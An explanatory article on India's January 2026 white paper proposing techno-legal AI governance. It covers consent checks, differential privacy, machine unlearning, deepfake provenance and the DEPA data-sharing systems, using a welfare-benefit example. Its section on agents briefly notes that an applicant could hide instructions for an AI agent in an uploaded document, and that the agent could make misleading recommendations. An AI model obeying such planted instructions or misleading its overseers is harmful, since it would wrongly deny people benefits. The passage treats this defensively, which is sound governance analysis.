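# India's white paper on a techno-legal framework for AI governance

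## What is the white paper, and whom does it address?

*Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework* is a white paper on how India should govern artificial intelligence. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India (OPSA) released it on 23 January 2026. OPSA proposes that organisations build their existing duties under Indian law into AI systems as technical controls, from the first collection of data to the behaviour of the finished system. This approach would rely partly on India's digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems that Indians use for identity, payments and data exchange. India has no general AI law, and OPSA does not ask for one.

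The Principal Scientific Adviser, a post Ajay Kumar Sood held when the white paper came out, advises the government on science and technology. His office does not regulate. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the national guidelines that came out two months before the white paper, list the office among "advisory bodies", separately from regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India.

### How the paper came about

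In February 2025, at a meeting in Paris, Sood named a techno-legal framework among India's priorities for AI governance, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Second India France AI Policy Roundtable* (2025). The white paper came out of a roundtable that OPSA held in New Delhi on 22 December 2025 with the iSPIRT Foundation, a volunteer technology policy group, and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university. Sood told the participants that India was ready for a techno-legal approach and asked them to consider every plausible way of building one, according to Lokmat Times' *India ready to adopt techno-legal approach to AI governance* (2025). OPSA promised an explanatory white paper incorporating their suggestions and published it a month later, shortly before India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Some references date the paper to 2025 because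 of the December meeting.

Much of the discussion was about trade-offs. The two moderators, Hari Subramanian of iSPIRT and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, pointed out that stricter protection of personal data can make a system perform worse. Other participants brought up copyright and the difficulty of regulating systems whose output varies from one run to the next. According to AI Spectrum India, those present included officials from OPSA and from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, along with academics, the head of a law university's policy centre and two company founders. The list is partial, but it includes nobody from a sectoral regulator. That is a gap, because a technical check saves a firm little trouble unless its regulator accepts it as proof of compliance.

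The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (OPSA) has published three papers in its series "Emerging Policy Priorities for India's AI Ecosystem". *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* appeared in December 2025, the techno-legal paper in January 2026 and *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* in March 2026. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, OPSA describes them as explanatory briefs to stimulate discussion, whose views "should not be construed as formal policy positions of the Office".

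Press coverage mostly omitted that caution. IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* presents the document as an outline of India's approach. A report by the news agency ANI, carried by Public TV, says the government plans to offer incentives to responsible firms, but an advisory office cannot commit the government to that. The law firm AMLEGALS is more accurate in its commentary, which says that the paper has no force of law but will probably influence later sector rules, public procurement and what regulators expect of companies.

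The idea is still under consideration in the ministry that could act on it. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

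### What "techno-legal" means

IANS reports that OPSA defines the techno-legal approach as a practical, ecosystem-wide model that builds governance into the design and operation of AI systems by default.

Suppose the law forbids a company to use a person's data without their consent. Under ordinary regulation, the rule is written in a statute, but the company's database doesn't enforce it, so the company can still retrieve the records without consent. If it does, the person may find out and complain, or an auditor may notice, and a regulator then investigates. By that time, the company may have trained a model on the data.

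In a techno-legal design, software checks that each request to a database includes a valid digital record of the person's consent, and releases no data without one. iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, which four of the group's volunteers wrote in September 2025, describes such a check and sums up the philosophy as "architecture enforces what law requires".

The check can establish that a valid consent record exists, but not that the person understood what they were agreeing to. It also provides little control over the data after release. The iSPIRT volunteers concede that current technology may be unable to limit later uses in advance, and they suggest testing for violations afterwards.

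The techno-legal approach is usually contrasted with "command-and-control" regulation, in which a regulator lists the risks in advance and tells firms in detail how to handle each. OPSA considers this insufficient for AI because the systems adapt, spread quickly and cross borders, according to a summary from the Independent Directors Databank (2026), an Indian register of company directors. DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* adds that Indian authorities typically invoke the provisions on impersonation, obscenity or defamation only after the harm has occurred. OPSA warns that a system's bias or privacy violations are extremely hard to correct once it is trained or in wide use.

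The Databank calls the proposal a "law-plus" model, in which the statutes stay in force and regulators and courts still have to deal with whatever the controls miss. iSPIRT's volunteers call techno-legal regulation the only practicable way to regulate AI at scale, but even iSPIRT accepts in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* that technology alone may be unsuited to assigning liability and enforcing penalties. Technology can still give courts a record of who did what.

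It is harder to say how much law can be turned into software. Consent is well suited to this because a valid record of it either exists or doesn't. The iSPIRT volunteers hold that any policy can run as code if its rules are unambiguous and computable. That is true, but it is a large concession, since statutes are full of words like "reasonable" and "fair". To get around this, the volunteers want regulators to set an outcome, such as privacy during model training, and leave the method to engineers. Such a rule does not go out of date when the technology changes, but somebody must still judge whether a given method achieves the outcome. For that, iSPIRT relies on agreed metrics and regular audits, which are familiar regulatory tools with known drawbacks.

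OPSA's framework has four pillars, as set out in AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*:

- standardised automated checks, which let different organisations test for the same thing in the same way, without an official going through each case by hand;
- measurable accountability through audit trails, meaning logs of what a system did that an outsider can inspect later;
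- low-cost compliance through public infrastructure, so that a firm can use shared systems such as DigiLocker, the government's service for official digital documents, and need not build everything itself;
- readiness for future change.

The first and last of these are in tension, because a check has to stay stable long enough to become a standard, while the techniques it relies on keep changing. Little is ready to be standardised at present. According to DT Next, OPSA itself concedes that many of the tools are immature, follow no common standard and have no formal legal recognition.

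### What the November 2025 guidelines had already said

The term was in official use before the white paper. A committee that MeitY appointed in July 2025 wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Sood, who also wrote the preface, unveiled them on 5 November (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The Guidelines are not binding. A later statement (Press Information Bureau, 2025) describes them as principle-based and not prescriptive, with enforcement left to the sectoral regulators. Based on its assessment of the risks, the committee judged that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage.

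The committee defined a techno-legal approach as embedding legal requirements in a system's design so that regulatory principles become automatically enforceable. It summarized this as "digital architecture enforces what law requires", which adds one word to iSPIRT's slogan from two months earlier.

The Guidelines reserve techno-legal measures for cases with a clear regulatory objective, such as data protection or non-discrimination, and a likely benefit to a large number of people. They add that such measures work best after testing. The committee's examples were content authentication (establishing whether AI made or altered content), privacy-preserving tools for AI development, and transparency in automated decisions that affect a person's life or livelihood.

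The committee also examined a design for training AI models on personal data that builds on DEPA, India's architecture for sharing data by consent. It found that the design would make the use of personal data easier to audit, but that the privacy techniques could lower a model's scores on some benchmarks and the design could do little about a model's effects after training. The committee therefore wanted bias audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific rules alongside it. It said techno-legal measures should "buttress" existing policy. iSPIRT's volunteers would give technology the larger role, suggesting regulation that is 80 percent technology and 20 percent human for a field whose failures nobody can list in advance.

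Critics thought the Guidelines lacked substance. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* criticizes them for moving straight to self-regulation and being specific only about deepfakes. This is slightly unfair, given the passage on DEPA, but a developer who read the Guidelines in November 2025 would not have learned which controls to install or when.

The white paper adds most here, because OPSA takes what the committee had treated as one aid among several and makes it the organising idea. OPSA argues that governance "must operate inside AI systems themselves", as Bansal (2026) puts it in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*. It divides the life of a system into five stages, from data collection to AI agents, and sets out risks and controls for each, as Werner (2026) describes in *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework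 to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design*. The institutional proposals are less new, since the national coordinating group, its expert committee, the safety institute, the incident database and the incentives for voluntary good conduct all appear in the Guidelines.

The committee advised using techno-legal measures that had already been tried. OPSA extends the approach more widely, to every stage of an AI system's life, but acknowledges that many of the tools are not ready.

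### What OPSA asks, and of whom

According to the ANI report, the white paper is intended for industry, academia, government, developers of AI models, the deployers who put those models into service, and the people who use them. OPSA wants considerably more from some of these groups than from others.

OPSA asks ministries and regulators to work to uniform standards. It criticises "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes" and wants a coordinating group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to align the authorities, look for gaps in regulation and recommend amendments to the law. Public bodies would also report AI system failures to the national incident database. Many of these bodies run AI systems themselves, so the requests to deployers also apply to them.

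The longest list of measures is for developers and deployers. The Independent Directors Databank mentions consent-based access to data, privacy-enhancing technologies (techniques that limit what anyone can learn about individuals from data), impact assessments, bias tests, audit logs, monitoring of running systems, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Most of the earlier measures naturally fall to whoever builds the model, and monitoring falls to whoever operates it. Larger or riskier deployments would face stricter requirements. OPSA also encourages companies to publish transparency reports voluntarily.

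OPSA expects organisations to set up internal techno-legal teams. AMLEGALS describes their job as putting the technical safeguards in place and managing risk throughout development. In its longer commentary, the firm says engineers and compliance staff therefore design accountability together instead of working in separate departments. In the consent check, for example, a lawyer can say what counts as valid consent and an engineer can make a database test for it, but if the two never talk, the database may test for the wrong thing.

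According to DT Next, OPSA acknowledges that small companies, startups and public agencies often lack the expertise and tools to conduct audits, document their compliance or monitor a system in real time. It proposes to make compliance cheaper through standard tools and public infrastructure, and to require less of low-risk systems. AMLEGALS doubts that this will be enough for every small enterprise. A startup with six employees can connect to a shared consent system, but it still needs someone who understands what the system checks.

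OPSA mainly wants knowledge from researchers. The expert committee would draw on law, public policy, machine learning, AI safety and cybersecurity, and researchers, civil society organisations, companies and public bodies would submit incident reports. ANI's list of those who would report omits private individuals, although the Guidelines had explicitly stated a hope of including them.

OPSA asks very little of ordinary users. It distinguishes them from what it calls AI subjects, the people whom an AI system's decision affects, whether or not they have used the system. For example, a family that loses a welfare payment because a model flagged its application has not used AI in any ordinary sense. It accepted no terms of service and may not know that a model was involved. AMLEGALS reports that OPSA wants specific protections for people in this position, and names welfare schemes as the setting.

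## How would legal requirements be built into an AI system at each stage?

OPSA's five stages are data collection, protection of data in use, training and model assessment, safe inference (running the finished model on new cases), and trusted agents. According to Werner, it considers privacy, security, fairness, intellectual property and safety risks at each stage. Most published summaries list the controls without tying them to stages, but it is usually clear where a control has to operate.

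Suppose a state government department pays a monthly benefit to poor households and uses a model to decide who is eligible. The department trained the model on past applications, with each applicant's income, household size and landholding as inputs.

### Data collection

According to DT Next, OPSA warns that poorly regulated data collection can permanently build discrimination, privacy breaches and intellectual property violations into a model, and that these flaws then spread into healthcare, finance and welfare. In the benefit scheme, the department might train its model on bank records that people had shared only to get a loan. Or it might train the model on old applications that came mostly from towns, which would make it unreliable on farm incomes.

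The consent check covers the bank records if it compares the purpose of each request with the purpose the account holder agreed to. To catch unrepresentative data, iSPIRT's volunteers suggest using software to compare each demographic group's share of a dataset with a regulator's baseline. If 8 percent of the state's poor households speak a minority language but only 1 percent of the records come from those households, the department would discover the gap before training.

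Much of a welfare department's data was collected before digital consent records existed. AMLEGALS says organisations must bring such data into compliance through notices, mapping and documentation. This work is slow, and software can't do it alone. India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act), lets the state use some personal data to provide benefits without fresh consent, so the software must check for a legal basis other than consent in those cases.

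Requiring consent can distort the data. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* describes how, in 2004, the Canadian Stroke Network required hospitals to get each patient's consent before adding their records to a national registry. In-hospital mortality was 6.9 percent among the patients who consented and 21.7 percent among the rest. A model trained only on the consenting patients would have badly underestimated how often strokes kill. iSPIRT has an interest in this argument because it promotes a training system that relies less on individual consent. Still, the same problem could easily occur in welfare, where the poorest applicants may be the least able to complete a digital form.

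A representative dataset can still produce an unfair model. If officials spent years turning away eligible widows, a model trained on records of those decisions will tend to refuse widows too, even if the records contain the right number of them.

### Protection of data in use

Organisations routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but ordinary software has to decrypt data before processing it, so whoever runs the computer may be able to read it. A finished model can also leak information. According to the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2025), outsiders can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. If the benefit is for people with a certain illness, knowing that someone's record was in the data is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

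OPSA promotes homomorphic encryption and differential privacy, according to AMLEGALS. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. In some versions, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum, so a contractor could add up an applicant's wages and pension without seeing either. These calculations are slower, and the moderators of OPSA's December 2025 roundtable listed throughput among the key metrics, *India's AI Governance Shift* (IANS, 2025) reports. A clean room is faster because it decrypts the data, but only inside isolated hardware that its operator cannot look into. DEPA uses such clean rooms, according to iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing*.

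These techniques hide the inputs, but the result may still reveal personal information. If the department asks for the average income in a hamlet with one household, the result is that household's income.

Differential privacy limits what the answer reveals by adding random noise. A calculation M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

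P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's presence in the database can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. Someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person was included.

Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε is enough to meet the definition. This distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1.

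To illustrate with figures that are not from the white paper, suppose the department publishes the number of eligible households in two language groups, whose true counts are 10,000 and 40. Noise of 14 is 0.14 percent of the large group but 35 percent of the small one. About one time in seven, the published figure for the small group would be off by more than 20 households. Raising ε to 1 reduces the typical error to 3.5 percent of the small group, but one person's presence in the data can then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

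When engineers train a model this way, they limit how far any one record can change it and add noise to each update. Accuracy again tends to fall most for small groups, because they have few records over which the noise can average out. This helps explain why, according to AMLEGALS, OPSA acknowledges that privacy safeguards can reduce a model's usefulness or inclusivity. Engineers can calculate how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy, but somebody in the department still has to choose ε, and that choice affects whose cases the model may get wrong.

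Vision IAS's *White Paper on 'Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework'* (2026), a summary for civil service candidates, also lists synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The same difficulty arises here, because forty households are too few to show reliable patterns, and records that imitate them closely may expose the households.

### Training and model assessment

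A model can be accurate on average and still do harm. According to AMLEGALS, OPSA encourages algorithmic impact assessments to find unequal outcomes before a system goes into use. For the benefit model, the department would write down who could lose the payment, how badly that would hurt them and how they could appeal. OPSA also wants developers to publish a standard information sheet on each model's intended use, training data, performance limits and bias risks. How useful these documents are depends on how candidly people fill them in.

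Bias tests are more objective because testers run the model on cases with known answers and compare how often it wrongly refuses people in different groups. India already has tools for this, including Nishpaksh for fairness audits and ParakhAI for audits that involve the public, according to Next IAS's *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework* (2026), another exam-preparation summary.

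Error rates for small groups are imprecise even without added noise. If the model wrongly refuses 4 of 40 eligible households from the small language group, the measured error rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 23 percent. To test for bias by language or caste, the department has to record language or caste, although data protection rules require it to collect as little data as possible. According to the Independent Directors Databank, OPSA acknowledges this conflict between fairness and data minimisation and asks organisations to document how they weighed the risks, rather than setting one rule for everyone.

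Red-teamers look for failures that ordinary tests miss. They might submit forged income certificates, or spell one applicant's name three ways to see whether the model's answer changes. They can show that a weakness exists, but if they find none, the system may still have one they didn't think to test for.

### Removing someone's data after training

Suppose an applicant uses their legal right to erasure to have the department delete their data. Deleting the database entry is easy, but the entry has already influenced the model. Effective erasure has to remove that influence too, as the EDPB explains. For deep neural networks, however, nobody knows exactly how a given record affected the model's parameters.

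The department could retrain the model without the record. This might take minutes for a small eligibility model, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result with less computation. One way is to split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that deleting a record means retraining only one model. This guarantees that the record no longer affects the system, but the developer has to plan for it from the start, and splitting 40 households among ten models leaves each with only about four to learn from.

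Other methods adjust the trained model to approximately cancel the record's influence. Proving that this worked is hard because the natural test is to compare the result with a model retrained without the record, and the developer wanted to avoid the expense of retraining. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) argues that there are "sometimes sizable" gaps between current techniques and what compliance with the European Union's AI Act would require. iSPIRT goes further and calls unlearning without full retraining an unsolved problem. That is fair for most large models in use, but too sweeping for models designed to allow such unlearning.

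What counts as removal also depends on the purpose. Experts at a July 2025 roundtable of the Future of Privacy Forum, or FPF, discussed removing information from a model and from the overall system around it. A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating someone's address may be enough to prevent a leak, but it doesn't erase the address from the model.

In practice, according to Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, companies' privacy teams delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but do not retrain models already trained on it. Kota defends this as good-faith compliance but concedes that no enforcement action has tested it.

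Unlearning can also harm people whose data remains in the model's training set. Removing even one record may distort the comparisons between groups on which a model's fairness depends, and correcting for this may introduce new biases, according to Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026). OPSA is similarly concerned that large-scale erasure could reduce performance for under-represented linguistic and cultural groups, Vision IAS reports. OPSA therefore proposes "impact-aware" withdrawal. Large-scale unlearning requests would be assessed for fairness, with safeguards if the removal would make the model worse for such groups, according to the exam-preparation site Khan Global Studies.

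AMLEGALS reasonably calls this one of the more controversial proposals. Deleting one person's data reduces the model's accuracy more for the small language group than for the large one. The safeguard is therefore most likely to obstruct erasure for minorities, the people it is meant to help. A department could avoid this by deleting the data anyway and collecting more from willing members of the group, or by sending the group's cases to a human official.

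### Safe inference

Conditions change after the model is put into service. Suppose the land office switches its records from hectares to acres without telling the welfare department. Every holding now looks about two and a half times as large, and the model starts refusing eligible farmers. Runtime monitoring would detect the jump in refusals within days and alert an official. It wouldn't identify the cause, and it would miss an error present from the start, because that error wouldn't cause a jump in refusals.

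Filters, which some vendors call AI firewalls, screen what goes into a model and what comes out. If the department offers a chatbot for applicants, a filter can block a reply that contains another person's twelve-digit Aadhaar number, because the pattern is easy to recognise. Attempts to manipulate the chatbot are harder to catch, since an attacker can keep rewording them. The filter also won't catch a wrongful refusal that is worded politely.

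Audit logs help after something has gone wrong. iSPIRT's volunteers propose a log of signed receipts, each of which would record a user identifier, the versions of the model and dataset, the type of operation, the time and the responsible operator. Entries could be added but not removed, and cryptographic fingerprints would link them so that an auditor could detect whether anyone had changed an old one. To protect privacy, the receipts would leave out the inputs and outputs.

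This is a sensible design for proving that a decision took place, but an applicant who appeals needs to know which income figure the model used. The volunteers would release extra details through a lawful process, but that only works if the department has kept those details, and keeping them creates a privacy risk.

### Content provenance and deepfakes

Generative models bring a different risk at this stage, such as a fake video in which a minister tells beneficiaries to pay a fee or lose their benefit. Rules India adopted in February 2026 give platforms three hours to remove such content once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Other accounts may have copied the video by then, which is why OPSA considers takedowns insufficient. Next IAS adds that deepfakes pass through a chain of generation tools,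 platforms, bots and infrastructure providers, and that removing one from a single platform leaves the rest of the chain intact.

OPSA proposes content provenance, in which the software that makes or edits a video attaches a signed record of the tool used and the changes made. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so it no longer matches if the file is later altered. A watermark, which is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, can survive when the attached record is lost. According to the law firm JSA (2025), the November 2025 Guidelines had already pointed industry towards watermarks and unique identifiers in line with C2PA, an international provenance standard.

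Both methods work best when people cooperate. A screenshot discards the attached record, heavy editing can damage a watermark, and a fraudster can use software that adds neither. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether a video is genuine, and a valid one shows where the video came from but not whether its content is true. Provenance is more useful for genuine material. If the ministry signed all its videos and phones displayed the signature clearly, beneficiaries would have a reason to distrust an unsigned one.

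### Trusted agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software. In the benefit scheme, an agent might fetch an applicant's land record, compare it with the tax database, draft a decision and stop or start the payment. An error can then cause a missed payment rather than just a bad recommendation.

Summaries of the white paper give little detail on this stage. The Independent Directors Databank mentions "agent-level controls", and Vision IAS reports that OPSA wants human supervision at critical decision points. In practice, the department would start by limiting the agent's permissions. It might let the agent read land records but not change them, and recommend a refusal but not stop a payment. These limits hold even when the agent goes wrong, for instance because an applicant hid instructions for it in an uploaded document. The agent could still misuse the permissions it has,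 for example by making a misleading recommendation.

Human approval is meant to catch that, but an official who has to approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The audit trail will record when the official clicked "approve", but not whether they read the file. A department that takes approval seriously would limit the number of cases per official and check how often officials overrule the agent, because the approval step is probably a formality if they never do.

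### AI users and AI subjects

In the benefit scheme, the AI user is the official and the AI subject is the household. Many familiar protections, such as privacy settings, terms of service or the freedom to switch products, are for users. A household that needs the money can't apply elsewhere, and its consent to data sharing is hardly free if refusing means losing the benefit. According to Next IAS, AI subjects also usually lack an effective way to contest a decision.

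Privacy technology does little to prevent harm from an AI system's decisions. *You Still See Me* (2024) notes that people may be technically "un-seen" while developers build a system and still come under its scrutiny once it runs. For example, differential privacy protects the past applicants in the training data, but it doesn't help a family that applies for the first time next year and is wrongly refused.

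People affected by an AI system's decision mainly need to be told that a model was involved, given a reason they can understand, and able to reach someone with the power to change the decision. AMLEGALS reports that OPSA wants people affected by high-impact systems to get meaningful explanations so that they can seek review or redress. Next IAS recommends disclosure of AI use, grievance systems and regular demographic audits. Software can send the notice and keep the records, but the department has to pay for staff to hear appeals.

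### Which duties can software check?

The benefit scheme shows how unevenly legal duties lend themselves to automation.

| Duty | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A valid record covers this data and purpose | Whether the applicant understood and could refuse |
| Limits on purpose | The request names a permitted purpose | Whether a new use is close enough to the old one |
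| Erasure | The record is gone from listed databases | Whether its remaining influence on the model matters |
| Non-discrimination | Approval and error rates for each group | Which differences are unjustified |
| Explanation | The applicant received a notice with reasons | Whether the reasons are good enough to contest |

Fairness is the hardest requirement to build in. Suppose 1,000 households apply from each of two districts, and 600 are eligible in one but only 300 in the other. A perfect model approves 60 percent in the first district and 30 percent in the second, so its error rates are equal, at zero, but its approval rates differ. The department could equalise the approval rates only by deciding some cases wrongly. Software can calculate both measures, but it can't determine which one the law requires. iSPIRT's volunteers reply that they would encode only specific requirements that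 regulators and courts have already defined. That is reasonable, but it leaves regulators and courts to decide what fairness requires, which is the difficult part. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also warns that fairness can be too dependent on context for technical approaches alone.

According to DT Next, OPSA admits that many of these tools are not ready and expects deployment to keep outpacing safeguards until the tools work at scale. The definition of differential privacy is exact, but it doesn't specify which ε a welfare department should use. Fraudsters can ignore the technical standard for provenance, and unlearning for large models still lacks a dependable method. Until the tools gain legal recognition, a department cannot be sure that a court would accept their results as evidence.

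The department may also be using a model it did not build. Vision IAS notes that a model trained abroad may lack Indian safeguards, and a buyer cannot control how the developer collected the data or trained on it, because that work is already done. The ICO suggests asking suppliers which demographic groups a model was trained on and what bias they found. The department can also test the model on its own applicants, monitor it and keep logs, but it cannot check consent for data it has never seen.

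## What would India's digital public infrastructure contribute?

Several controls in the benefit scheme depend on facts that the welfare department can't verify alone, such as whether an applicant agreed to share a bank record or whether an income certificate is genuine. India already runs shared systems that can verify such facts for hundreds of millions of people. According to the Independent Directors Databank, OPSA wants to use four of them (Aadhaar, DigiLocker, UPI and DEPA) to spread techno-legal compliance.

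### What the four systems do

Aadhaar, India's national digital identity, gives residents a 12-digit number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans, which banks and public offices can use to confirm who they are. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money between accounts at different banks in real time and now works in eight countries, according to the Press Information Bureau. DigiLocker lets people fetch official documents in digital form from the authority that issued them. DEPA is a design for how one organisation can share a person's data with another, with consent recorded in a form that software can read.

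*Decoding DPI*, a monograph from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, defines digital public infrastructure partly by its open standards and interoperability, which let many organisations connect in the same way.

The four systems are not equally useful for governing AI. The welfare department could use Aadhaar to attach a consent record to the right person. It could use DigiLocker to get an income certificate directly from the issuing office, which would defeat most forgeries. UPI's role is less clear, since transferring money doesn't show whether a model is fair or lawful. It matters mainly as a precedent, because competing banks and apps all agreed to use it. Only DEPA bears directly on AI, and most of the argument is about it.

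### How consent works in DEPA

The only part of DEPA in wide use is the Account Aggregator system for financial data, which opened in 2021. A shopkeeper applying for a loan, for example, can use it to share six months of bank statements with the lender.

1. The lender sends its request through an account aggregator, a company that the Reserve Bank of India licenses to manage consent. The aggregator shows the request to the shopkeeper on her phone.
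2. If she agrees, the aggregator creates a digitally signed consent record that states the purpose, the data covered and how long the permission lasts.
3. Her bank checks the signature, and checks that the permission covers this request and is still in force.
4. If the record is valid, the bank encrypts the statements and sends them to the lender through the aggregator, which can't read them. Otherwise the bank sends nothing.

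By September 2026 the Account Aggregator system had handled 500 million consents, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). More than 1,100 regulated institutions were using it, and customers had linked over 310 million accounts, about 11 percent of the 2.8 billion that could share data. In the financial year to March 2026, lenders used it for 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees. These loans made up 8.4 percent of India's retail and small-business lending by value and 11.8 percent by number, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026), so they were smaller on average than other loans.

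These figures all come from Sahamati, the system's self-regulatory body, which has an interest in the system's success. The finance ministry's Department of Financial Services also cites Sahamati for its count. Still, the system is clearly well past the pilot stage.

Public understanding of the system is less advanced. In 2024, CGAP, a financial inclusion research group, surveyed 1,860 smartphone users with Sahamati (CGAP, 2025). Among those who had not come across the system while getting a loan, 30 percent had heard of it. The system covers only financial data. Consent managers, the equivalent intermediaries for other personal data, could apply to register only from 13 November 2026, according to *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026).

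iSPIRT acknowledges that once the statements leave the bank, neither the shopkeeper nor her bank can see whether the lender uses them only to compute a credit score or also to work out what else to sell her. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who writes the newsletter *Ex Machina*, likewise wrote in November 2024 that the system had put most data protection principles into code, but not use limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the agreed purpose.

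### Why shared systems might make compliance cheaper

At the end of March 2026, 179 institutions were supplying data through the Account Aggregator system and 989 were receiving it, according to the Department of Financial Services. Linking every supplier to every recipient separately would take about 177,000 connections. With a common standard, each institution connects once for each role, so about 1,170 connections are enough. The actual reduction is smaller, because few lenders need data from every supplier. It matters most to small firms, because a large bank has little reason to negotiate separately with a startup.

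iSPIRT extends this argument to AI safeguards. As legal demands on AI developers grow, the cost of meeting them favours companies that can afford specialists, and shared safeguards would reduce that advantage. iSPIRT's example is a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine in the United States, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating custom agreements and connecting their computer systems. Standard contracts and software could have saved them much of that work.

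The argument for shared infrastructure is sound for tasks that are the same everywhere, such as checking a signature or recording consent, but weaker for tasks that depend on the particular model, such as judging its error rates. Using shared infrastructure can also cost money. iSPIRT expects specialist intermediaries, which it calls Data Collaboratives, to prepare datasets and run the secure environments, and thinks most of them will be for-profit businesses. Nobody has yet published what a small hospital or startup would pay.

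### DEPA Training

The Account Aggregator system shares one person's data at a time, but training a model requires many people's records at once. Suppose three hospitals want to help a startup train a model that finds brain tumours in MRI scans. Under DEPA Training, each hospital would sign an electronic contract stating what the startup may do with the scans. Each would then upload its encrypted scans to a clean room, which would decrypt them only after checks confirmed it met the security and contract conditions. The startup's code would train the model there, and only the finished model and the logs would leave.

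Each hospital also sets a privacy budget, a cap on how much anyone can learn about one patient from all the training runs. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of the runs add up, so a hospital with a budget of ε = 2 could allow four runs at ε = 0.5 each before the software blocked any more. Including one patient's record could make any combination of results from those four runs at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

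That guarantee usually applies to each record separately. If a patient has had scans at all three hospitals, and the software treats them as three people, her data can change the likelihood of a result in a single run at ε = 0.5 by a factor of up to about 4.5, instead of about 1.6. To prevent this, the software would need a common identifier to link her three records, but hospitals normally remove identifiers to protect privacy.

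iSPIRT has released open-source code with worked examples on COVID-19 data, brain scans and credit defaults. On 30 October 2026 MeitY unveiled a draft *DEPA for AI Training Handbook*, prepared with iSPIRT, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). Its drafters estimate that the framework could unlock $500 billion in AI-driven value for India's economy by 2030. That figure is a projection for a system that has yet to be piloted. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) suggests a finished system, but pilots in finance and healthcare are only planned, according to Abrar (2026), in *India's DEPA Framework*.

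### DEPA Private Inferencing

Private Inferencing uses the clean room to run a finished model, or any other calculation, on a person's data. It is already in commercial use between a bank and a financial technology company, which iSPIRT does not name. The company uses it to check whether a customer already has an account at the bank. It encrypts the customer's phone number and tax number and sends them to a clean room that holds the bank's customer list. A separate service releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves that it is running approved code. The clean room then compares the details, returns a yes or no and keeps nothing.

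iSPIRT reports more than 2 million such queries in the first two weeks, with 99 percent answered in under a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that the privacy machinery is fast enough for ordinary business. It is not yet much evidence about AI, because looking up a name in a customer list doesn't need a model.

The bank can't read or keep the company's data, but both sides must rely on the makers of the chips and on Samyog, a non-profit body set up to approve the code and run the key service. The company also learns where its customer banks, and the clean room has no control over how the answer is used.

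### AI Chain

AI Chain is a proposed log that would track data and models as they pass between organisations. In iSPIRT's *DEPA AI Chain*, Subodh Sharma describes a record that runs from consent and licensing through training to the distribution of the model's output. If the tumour model later missed a cancer, an investigator could see which version the hospital had used, which datasets had gone into it and who had signed for each step.

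The log would use Merkle trees, which combine the cryptographic fingerprints of entries in pairs until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final fingerprint. An auditor can also check one entry without reading the rest. In a log of a million entries, this takes about 20 fingerprints, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one.

These methods reveal tampering, but they don't show whether an entry is accurate. If a hospital signs for a dataset that contains wrong diagnoses, the log will show a valid signature and no tampering. Sharma accepts this limit, and also that the chain cannot be used to judge bias and that organisations outside it can ignore its rules.

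### Who supports which part

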